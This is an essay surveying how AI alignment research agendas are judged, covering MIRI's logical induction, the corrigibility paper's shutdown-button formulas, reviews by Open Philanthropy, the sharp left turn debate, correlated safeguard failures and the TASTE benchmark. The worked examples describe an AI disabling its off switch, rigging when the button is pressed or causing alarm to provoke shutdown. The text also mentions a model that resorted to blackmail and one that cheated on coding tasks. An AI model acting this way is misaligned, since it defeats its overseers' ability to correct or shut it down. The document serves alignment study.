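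Lakatos would have liked this, because the theory explained much more than its builders had put into it. MIRI had also publicly divided the problem into two parts in April 2016, five months before the main paper, so the goal was not chosen afterward to fit the result. The two parts were respecting logical relationships between claims and learning statistical patterns, such as the frequency of 7s. The simple methods for each part seemed incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. However, the researchers chose which properties to list, and they acknowledge that it was never clear what would count as a satisfactory solution.

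But none of the 12 properties is about safety. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their program as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and its good behavior may take an extremely long time to appear. One can replace a logical inductor's prices on the first billion days with nonsense and it will still be a logical inductor, because the definition only rules out mistakes that a trader can exploit without end. An expert who reviewed MIRI's earlier work made a similar objection to an earlier result. A system could meet that result's standard and still be certain of something unproved today, as long as it would correct itself with more computation. A system that missed some patterns could also be safe if it represented its uncertainty accurately.

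Soares replied that the team was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning. The models may do that, but no theorem about logical inductors can prove that filling those gaps makes an AI safer.

### Utility indifference: an off switch that nobody minds

The other component is about safety from the start. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

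Five years later he was one of the authors of a paper that tested a version of the idea. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an AI with a shutdown button. It takes an action, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes another action. The researchers wanted to give it goals that meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
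2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other AIs or new parts of itself only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Let U_N score outcomes by the AI's normal goal, and let U_S score them by the goal of shutting down safely. The simplest design uses U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the AI expects 100 points from its normal work, 10 points from a shutdown, and an even chance that someone will press the button. Its expected score is 55. If it can disable the button and lose only 5 points by doing so, it will score 95, so it disables the button. Raising the reward for shutting down to 200 points reverses the problem. The AI then expects 150 points if it doesn't interfere and 200 if it makes sure that someone presses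 the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

The two outcomes have to be worth the same. The compensating term, f, makes them so. If somebody presses the button after the AI has taken action a, the AI scores U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

and E means the expected value. In the example, f is 100 − 10, or 90 points. A shutdown is then worth 10 + 90 = 100 points, the same as carrying on, so the AI's expected score is 100 whatever the chance of a press. Disabling the button would reduce the value of its normal work to 95 and the compensation to 85, for a total of 95 either way. The AI leaves the button alone. If someone does press it, the AI can no longer change f, so the best it can do is shut down properly.

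So far the design looks like a success. Soares and colleagues then checked it against the rest of their list.

Requirement 4 fails first. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and software that ignores the shutdown button is slightly easier to write.

| | Software that obeys the button | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses it | 100 | 101 |
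| U_S if somebody presses it | 10 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, f | 90 | 1,101 |
| Total score if somebody presses it | 100 | 101 |

The second kind of software causes a disaster if there is a shutdown, but the compensation rises to cover the damage, so the AI chooses it to gain a single point. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the gain or how great the damage.

Requirements 2 and 3 fail in a stranger way, because the AI can gain by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the AI only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the value of "no press" is 10 points, and the compensation gives the AI 10 points after tails as well. It expects 10 points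 with the arm and 5 without, so it builds the arm. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the AI expects 0 points until it removes that arm.

The AI behaves as if promising to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. It would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a million points to a certain 100 if it could arrange a shutdown after every loss. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage whenever it is disappointed, so that people press the button for it.

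Only requirement 1 survives without qualification. The AI also meets requirement 5 in a sense, but the coin example shows that it pursues its normal goal in a way nobody wanted. These are failures that anyone can check with a pencil, and they apply to a definite formula, so nobody can answer that the proposal was meant differently. (Armstrong had a different version that avoided the problem with the machinery, but an AI using it would act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.)

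The paper doesn't prove that every combination of the two goals must fail, and offers only a suspicion that no simple one would work. It proposes a possible repair for the coin example, in which the AI reasons about what would have happened if the coin had landed the same way but no one had pressed the button. Both options would then be worth 5 points, and the arm would be pointless. The paper offers no such repair for the machinery, because requirements 4 and 5 are in tension. An AI that cares only about its normal goal until someone presses the button won't give up any of that goal to keep the button working. Requiring it to keep the button working no matter what would be no better, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

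Yudkowsky, another author, later wrote in comments published with Soares's that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work" and was still a lot of progress. The progress was specific enough that this was not just a way never to lose. People had previously only joked that it might be dangerous to hold the off switch, and now they had a formula, a list of requirements and two counterexamples. Others could use them without sharing MIRI's views. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, later presented the shutdown problem to academic decision theorists as an engineering problem they should help solve.

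### What outside reviewers could check

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. It asked for five of MIRI's best recent results. Eight outside academics and four technical advisers, including Christiano, wrote reviews, though not every reviewer read all the results. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda mattered.

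The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. It was much less sure about the agenda's potential than about MIRI's progress. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

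Some of the criticism was easy to settle. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of a main theorem and suspected they could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares agreed the proof was a bit lax, and a colleague published the missing steps. The same reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a simpler standard algorithm. Soares pointed to an example in the paper where that algorithm fails.

One adviser questioned the work's relevance, doubting that the problems of self-reference in logic would affect real AI systems, because those systems would rely on rules of thumb. Soares answered that a rule of thumb approximating something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either. Both positions are reasonable, and nothing in the papers under review could have decided between them.

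Soares had also written down his predictions beforehand. He gave one of the papers on logical uncertainty a 20% chance of a good reaction from an outside reviewer, a 60% chance of a lukewarm one and a 20% chance of a bad one. He correctly predicted the complaint that another paper had ignored standard simplifications. He gave a paper on theorem-proving software only a 10% chance of a good review, but it turned out to be the paper that most impressed a reviewer.

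These predictions didn't make the review a better test of the agenda, although Popper recommended predictions like them. MIRI had said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, since they wouldn't have time to understand why the problems mattered. If that is right, the lukewarm reviews are very weak evidence against the work. It would also make the agenda harder for outsiders to assess, because only people who had spent a long time talking to MIRI's researchers could judge it. Open Philanthropy said it knew of no compelling alternative to the approaches it was already using.

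The fifth result was an unpublished version of logical induction, which only Christiano and Dewey reviewed in 2016. In 2017, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed the work very positively. This was a main reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still skeptical. The funder had become more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, which is a good reason to pay for it. But this added confidence came from one expert's opinion, and nobody had yet used logical induction to make an AI safer.

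### Dewey's 10%

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017. He first tried to state MIRI's case, which he took to be that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. On this view, if its designers lack a satisfying account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed with much of this, including that existing accounts were unsatisfying.

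He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would fit the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, had existed for years without being used that way. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's approach. Given these doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% because he thought that training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of was more promising.

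Soares accepted Dewey's summary, with the important exception that he didn't expect most small errors to cause a catastrophe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely mean that the AI didn't work, or that its developers noticed the problem and couldn't fix it. He worried about choices that look minor early on but are very hard to undo. His example was a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He also thought AIXI was a poor comparison, because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He thought better comparisons were the theories of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, which people do use when they design software.

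Dewey then asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. Soares answered that MIRI had many predictable kinds of failure in mind, but that these usually didn't match research problems one-to-one. He said better understanding should help with many of them at once. Basic science often works this way, but the answer gives critics no particular failure to examine.

The table separates the claims in this exchange by what could settle them.

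| Claim | How someone could test it | What the reviews found |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's theorems are correct | Check the proofs | Gaps in one proof, which MIRI filled |
| The results are new and difficult | Compare them with earlier work | Mostly unimpressive, with exceptions |
| Theories of ideal reasoning help people fix real AI systems | Try to use one on a current system | Dewey knew of no success |
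| People are unlikely to build safe advanced AI without such a theory | No direct test until someone builds it | Judgment on both sides |
| Other research can't make up for its absence | Develop the alternatives and see where they fail | Judgment on both sides |

The third row was the most useful for both sides. Dewey said that he would learn a lot from attempts to apply such theories to existing systems, and that success there was most likely to raise his estimate. MIRI could have accepted this as a test, although Soares might have objected that it was unfair because current systems were too simple.

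The comparison in the last row was too unfavorable to MIRI. Dewey based his preferred alternative largely on Christiano's writing, and by early 2018 Christiano believed that iterated amplification needed more fundamental ingredients. Dewey was comparing two unfinished agendas, and he acknowledged that little work had been done on the one he preferred.

### Moving from loose plans to exact ones

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* offers a way to connect conceptual work to plans that a critic can attack. "Deconfusion" is MIRI's word for making an unclear idea clear enough to reason about. Demski treats Christiano's game as cooperative. The builder and the breaker both look for a plan that works, and each guards against a different kind of mistake.

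In the early game, plans and objections are informal. A good breaker looks for an objection that defeats as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical fault, that suggests the plan is plausible and worth making more exact. In the late game, both sides work with formal definitions and proofs.

Players often get stuck partway because they can't make a plan exact without deciding what they mean by words like "agent", "values" or "optimization". If the same word keeps causing trouble, it is worth clarifying. Demski thinks most of Alfonso's mistakes come from not understanding this game. Alfonso never describes his rocket's path precisely enough for Beth to show him where it goes wrong.

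Demski's favorite example of a useful concept is the quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from, for example, the best 1% of the things a person would ordinarily do, instead of searching for the very best action. If a person would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, the quantilizer will cause one at most one time in 10,000, because even if every catastrophic action is in the top 1%, choosing from that group makes each one only 100 times likelier. This argument doesn't require a definition of catastrophe, but it does assume that people's ordinary actions are safe enough, and a breaker can attack that assumption.

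Utility indifference fits Demski's account well. The builder's loose plan was to give an AI an off switch. When the breaker objected that the AI would seize the switch, the builder proposed making the AI indifferent to whether it was pressed. Once the builder had written down the compensating term, the breaker could reply with a theorem and a counterexample involving a coin. These objections also showed that nobody had decided what an AI should be willing to sacrifice to keep its off switch working while "otherwise" pursuing its goal.

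Logical induction has exact definitions and proofs, but it isn't a necessary part of any plan for a safe AI, so a breaker can attack only the mathematics. Demski warns that researchers who solve a sub-problem on its own can't be confident that the solution will fit into a complete plan.

Soares did suggest a connection, arguing that an AI needs to reason about what would happen if it acted differently, and that when its action is the output of a fixed program, this means reasoning about logically impossible events. For example, two identical AIs playing a game should notice that if one cooperates, so does the other. To do this properly, they need to assign probabilities to statements about their own programs, including some that must be false. The coin example seemed to call for better reasoning about what would have happened, so one could try to link the off switch to logical induction.

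The path is weaker than it looks. To solve the coin example, the AI only has to hold the coin fixed when it evaluates the case where nobody pressed the button, which doesn't require probabilities for logical statements. The machinery example is harder, and logical induction doesn't address it. A defender would have to describe a plan for a safe AI that fails without a good theory of logical uncertainty and works with one.

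### How the programme ended

MIRI added a second agenda in May 2016, on systems built with machine learning. In 2018 it described new directions, most of which it kept private, and in 2020 it said that this newer work had largely failed. It did not say that about agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another grant, of about $2.65 million over two years. In a strategy update in January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would come before research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

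This change counts against the claim that researchers could finish enough of the theory in time to matter, a claim that anyone proposing an agenda makes. It doesn't refute the ideas, because MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time, and a theory can be correct but finished too late to help.

In 2016, Soares agreed with his reviewers that, by default, people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI systems reasoned. But he was more optimistic than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Since then, developers have built the most capable systems with deep learning, and they still can't explain in a principled way how those systems reason. Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected agent foundations to help least in this situation.

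## Judging many plans at once: reviews, counter-charges and a test of agreement

In 2016, Nate Soares defended MIRI against outside reviewers who doubted that its theorems would make AI safer. In a 2022 post, he himself reviewed about a dozen research directions, most of them other people's, and asked whether each would help with one difficulty he considered central.

He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, and that the good behavior its developers taught it won't carry over nearly as well. He calls this the sharp left turn. The idea comes from human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors instincts, such as hunger, that led them to leave descendants. Then humans became much more capable, mostly by accumulating knowledge through culture instead of genes, and they used their new abilities to invent birth control,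 which lets people have fewer children.

Soares mainly asked whether a plan would deal with this difficulty if it succeeded, rather than whether it would succeed. He welcomed John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which looks for a common format for concepts, although he thought its key hypothesis was wrong. If Wentworth were right, developers might be able to find a given concept inside an AI even after its way of thinking had changed. By Soares's count, at least nine other approaches either assumed the difficulty away or tried to get around it.

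### Three plans and one question

Owen Cotton-Barratt helped develop a proposal called Truthful AI. In the review, an imaginary version of him suggests that developers train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares thinks this amounts to wishing that the hard problem were solved, because nobody knows how to make an AI keep any chosen goal through the sharp left turn, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is also much harder to specify than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Someone has to decide, for example, which ways of translating an AI's foreign concepts into human ones count as manipulation.

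Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that he and his co-authors hadn't been trying to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped that truthful AI, as a social institution, would leave society better placed to face hard problems, and that the topic would attract talented people who weren't otherwise thinking about alignment. He called asking a truthful AI for help with alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". He said Soares could berate him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but he didn't accept that he had missed the point. He couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and he worried that attacking it too early would produce work he would later consider irrelevant.

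The verdict still holds after this reply, since Cotton-Barratt agrees that Truthful AI doesn't address the difficulty. But the objection disputed a claim that the method would solve the problem, and Truthful AI claimed only that the research was worth doing. Anyone who asks the same question of every plan will run into this mismatch, because some plans have a different goal.

ELK came next. Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand it, so the imaginary opponent was another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In this version, developers use the reporter's answers to correct bad behavior early in training. The plan assumes that gradient descent can decode anything it can create.

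Soares warned that after the sharp left turn, an AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as human technology didn't come from genes, so more gradient descent might not correct them quickly. He also warned that the AI's new concepts might be unreadable. He imagined scientists who scan animals' brains throughout evolution and get good at reading the visual cortex, then find their tools of little use on a primate that has started thinking about topology. If the reporter becomes capable enough to keep up with the AI, developers have to keep it honest through a sharp left turn of its own, which is the same problem Truthful AI has.

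Something close to the second problem had already come up in ARC's game, when the breaker defeated a prize-winning idea with a predictor that adds a completely new way of predicting. The first problem challenges ELK more, because the game starts from a predictor trained by gradient descent. An AI that learns in some other way falls outside the game, so a solution to ELK as ARC stated it might not apply to that AI. A defender would have to argue that such an AI is implausible or explain which other part of the plan deals with it.

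For the third plan, Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation, Soares printed a real exchange. He hadn't been able to work out Armstrong's views from his published writing, and Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman asked to be quoted rather than paraphrased. Armstrong wants an AI's goals to be updated whenever its picture of the world becomes more complicated. His first test used images of faces with words written on them. In the labelled images, the expression and the word always match, so a classifier could learn either one. The unlabelled images include conflicts, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. A good classifier should detect that either feature could explain the labels and ask a person which was intended.

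Soares thought it would be embarrassing not to try this, but he couldn't see how it would help developers direct a very capable AI at anything in the first place. His colleague Rob Bensinger said that making an image classifier cautious and making a highly capable AI safe were different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Gorman agreed that one wasn't a scaled-up version of the other. She hoped some of the methods might generalize, and called this "a hopeful statement". Armstrong added that after many years of work he no longer expected the key insights to come from high-level philosophy or mathematics, at least for now. He thought practical experiments seemed necessary.

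This disagreement is about whether a partial result leads towards the goal, and experiments can provide some evidence. Armstrong planned to extend the approach from image classifiers to language models and other systems. Gorman's hope becomes more reasonable if the same method keeps working with few changes, but Bensinger's comparison looks right if each new kind of system needs a new method.

Editing that one exchange took so long that Soares decided not to check every dialogue this way. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans and apologized to anyone he had misrepresented, but readers still can't tell which of the other dialogues are accurate. Matolcsi's critique of ARC was easier to rely on because an ARC researcher confirmed that it described the plan well.

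The review also left things out. One commenter had constructed an agent and could prove that, with one parameter set high enough, it wouldn't try to kill everyone, although it would eventually at least match human intelligence. The commenter conceded that nobody could run the agent in its current form and that the proof relied on a strong assumption, but was baffled that almost nobody discussed it. If its assumptions hold, a proof like this answers Soares's question fairly directly.

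### What would count against the sharp left turn?

Soares wrote that, on his model, the hard problem appears "by default, in a pretty robust way". This is a stronger claim than he needed, because under Christiano's worst-case standard a plan fails if the sharp left turn is merely plausible. "By default" is a claim about what is likely, so it needs evidence.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that evidence is missing for the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu write for the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The book argues that if developers keep using anything like today's training methods, AI systems will end up with alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. It relies on the same comparison with evolution as the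 earlier 2022 review.

Barnett and colleagues would accept evidence short of a hostile superintelligence, but they want the theory to make predictions about earlier systems that people can check. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They note that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

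They also attack the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They consider gradient descent more like a person's upbringing. A child who grows up among people who all think that lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too.

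Their last main argument disputes the claim that people will get only one try. They say AI systems will pass through a long middle period in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can just switch off but which couldn't wipe out humanity. Developers can find and fix problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

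One reply is that however many problems developers fix in weak models, their methods still have to work at the critical moment, the first time an AI is able to win. This is correct, but the essay claims that the earlier fixes will teach developers what they need to know. The two sides disagree about how far lessons from the middle period carry over to that moment, as Gorman and Bensinger did.

Another reply is that the charge of being untestable for now applies equally to pessimistic and optimistic theories. Suppose one theory is that AI will remain friendly and another is that it will turn on people once it can win. Both predict polite chatbots today, so polite chatbots aren't evidence for one over the other.

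That is a good answer to anyone who treats polite chatbots as strong evidence of safety, but it doesn't defend a theory that would fit any observation. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims like "the sky may or may not be green," which rules out nothing, unlike "the sky is green" or "the sky is not green." They say the two failed to anticipate today's language models and have explained each new result only after seeing it.

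The 2022 review partly answers this accusation. Some people had told Soares that they would change their minds if language models turned out to be mysteriously bad at ethical questions. He protested that his model didn't predict this, or much more advance evidence at all. So this wasn't an excuse he invented for the 2025 book. His position is consistent, but it remains as hard to test as his critics say, because a forecast that little evidence will appear is hardly a risky prediction in Popper's sense.

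The essay's own theory of human drives has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AI misbehavior as evidence of alien drives, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human behavior. But models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do wrong will resemble something a person has done. The best candidates for alien behavior are models' strange reactions to inputs designed to defeat their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues dismiss these because they see no reason to expect that a superintelligence will face such inputs. That may be a good reason, but excluding these reactions leaves little that could count against the theory.

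A threat model (an account of how AI would come to do harm) is an unfinished theory too. It has free variables as well as components that people can attack. The sharp left turn, for example, leaves open how sudden and how large the change will be, and where the new abilities will come from. Yudkowsky asked Christiano for one setting of the free variables that answered every objection to amplification. Defenders of a plan can likewise ask Soares for one version of the turn that defeats every plan on his list.

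They can also ask for a test. Suppose developers train a model to admit its mistakes, using only programming tasks, and then try it on biology problems unlike any it trained on. The model solves 40% of the problems and admits 90% of its mistakes. A successor trained in the same way solves 80%. Its honesty has carried over along with its skill if it still admits about 90% of its mistakes, but not if it admits only 50%. If honesty carries over in many such tests, everyone should become less confident in the sharp left turn, provided that Soares had agreed beforehand that the jumps in ability were large enough to count. He can reply that no jump before the real one would count, but then he has to defend his prediction without any such evidence. Lakatos would ask, as he would of any research programme, that new versions of the theory rule out more than the old ones did.

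But a safety plan needs stronger evidence than a threat model. A developer who relies on a plan needs it to work, whereas a 10% chance that a threat is real is a good reason for caution. The lack of tested predictions is therefore a bigger problem for the book's conclusion that everyone will die than for the 2022 review, which mainly asked for more people to work on the problem.

### Techniques that fail together

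Soares wrote that he might start to think the odds were in humanity's favor if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated" agendas, even if he doubted each one. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked how uncorrelated existing techniques are.

The question matters because AI companies increasingly rely on defense in depth, stacking several imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will work when the others fail. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing.

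Even an unlikely shared weakness can account for most of the risk that every technique fails. Suppose each of the ten techniques has a 10% overall chance of failing, including a 5% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, and that they otherwise fail independently. With two of the techniques, the chance that both fail is about 5.3%. Adding the other eight lowers the chance that all fail only to about 5%.

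Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven general failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. They then judged each of the 49 combinations, using published results and their own reasoning. Besides debate, iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalization, they considered four other techniques:

- Human feedback rewards a model for outputs that people prefer.
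- AI feedback replaces those people with a model that follows written principles.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own.

The table below reorganizes their verdicts by failure mode.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
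|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the extra cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| AI systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
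| Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Alignment training generalizes in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques cheapest to add to today's training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) share five weaknesses, so combining them may help much less than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness in the table. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on adding debate to ordinary training, with representation engineering as a further safeguard. They think publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to pursue the expensive techniques.

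They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the existing safeguards. Suppose the existing safeguards fail 10% of the time. Adding a technique that fails 5% of the time, and only when the existing safeguards also fail, reduces the chance that everything fails together to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the existing safeguards, reduces it to 2%.

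The analysis can't supply numbers like these, and its authors call it highly exploratory. A mark in the table means only that the chance of failure is non-negligible. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception but fail against different deceptions, so their failures may be less correlated than the table suggests. Techniques in different rows can also fail together, for example if a sudden jump in ability makes deception more likely.

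Some of the verdicts also depend on how Dung and Mai filled the gaps in an unfinished plan. They assume that iterated amplification involves no pretraining, which is why they don't expect the effects of narrow bad training to spread. Developers who started from a pretrained model would lose that advantage. In their table, Dung and Mai list the technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two, and the case for pursuing it is weaker.

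Two of the seven conditions, alignment training that generalizes badly and a sudden jump in abilities, together come close to the sharp left turn. Dung and Mai judge that representation engineering will probably keep working however capable AI becomes. Soares was skeptical that interpretability tools, which include this technique, would still work on difficult concepts after the turn. Neither view is based on measurements, so choosing between them depends on how far one trusts expert judgment.

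### How often do experts agree?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) provides some evidence on this. It presents a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Building the benchmark first required finding out how often those researchers agree with each other.

They started with 93 proposals people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have inspired them, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals for 45 of the questions. The team recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them read the three proposals for each question, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements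 in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement. Afterward, Baig and colleagues compared researchers who hadn't talked to each other and found that they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance only for researchers who reported strong confidence after discussing the proposals. Their preferences matched those of people outside their discussion 68% of the time.

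The team therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a single researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. It also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had read both proposals in a pair, so some of these comparisons combine scores from two different people. The estimate also covers only the clearest cases, so agreement about proposals in general is probably lower.

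Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. The two largest categories are harder to resolve. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. The dispute over the sharp left turn is mostly about factual expectations, and a conversation can't settle it if neither side has the relevant evidence.

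The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Guessing on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about four of the other 18. Models seem to give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which the researchers were told not to focus on. When the team left the question out, models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs.

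Readers of the online summary of *TASTE* questioned its comparison of models with human researchers, partly because the researchers could discuss their scores and the models couldn't. One co-author granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their scores. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

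A bigger limitation is that the labels record researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. If the ten researchers share a mistaken belief, a model that avoids the mistake will lose points. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a conference and labelled them with the soundness scores that reviewers had given the papers. These labels are still judgments, although the reviewers had at least seen the finished work.

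The proposals in TASTE were also much easier to judge than most of the agendas Soares reviewed. They described experiments and were modelled on proposals for four-month projects by one or two people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than empirical or formal work. Other people can repeat an experiment or check a proof line by line, but when someone proposes a new concept or predicts how a future AI will think, reviewers have to rely much more on whether the argument seems right to them. If ten safety researchers hardly agreed at first about short experimental projects, they would probably agree even less about natural abstractions or the sharp left turn.

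Researchers could check this by repeating the 2022 review with the method Baig and colleagues used. Several reviewers would read descriptions that the plans' authors had approved and separately judge whether each plan would still work after a sharp left turn. They would then discuss their answers in pairs, revise them, and compare them with those of reviewers from other pairs. Transcripts of the discussions might be more useful than the scores, because they would show whether disagreements came from misreading a plan or from different expectations about AI.
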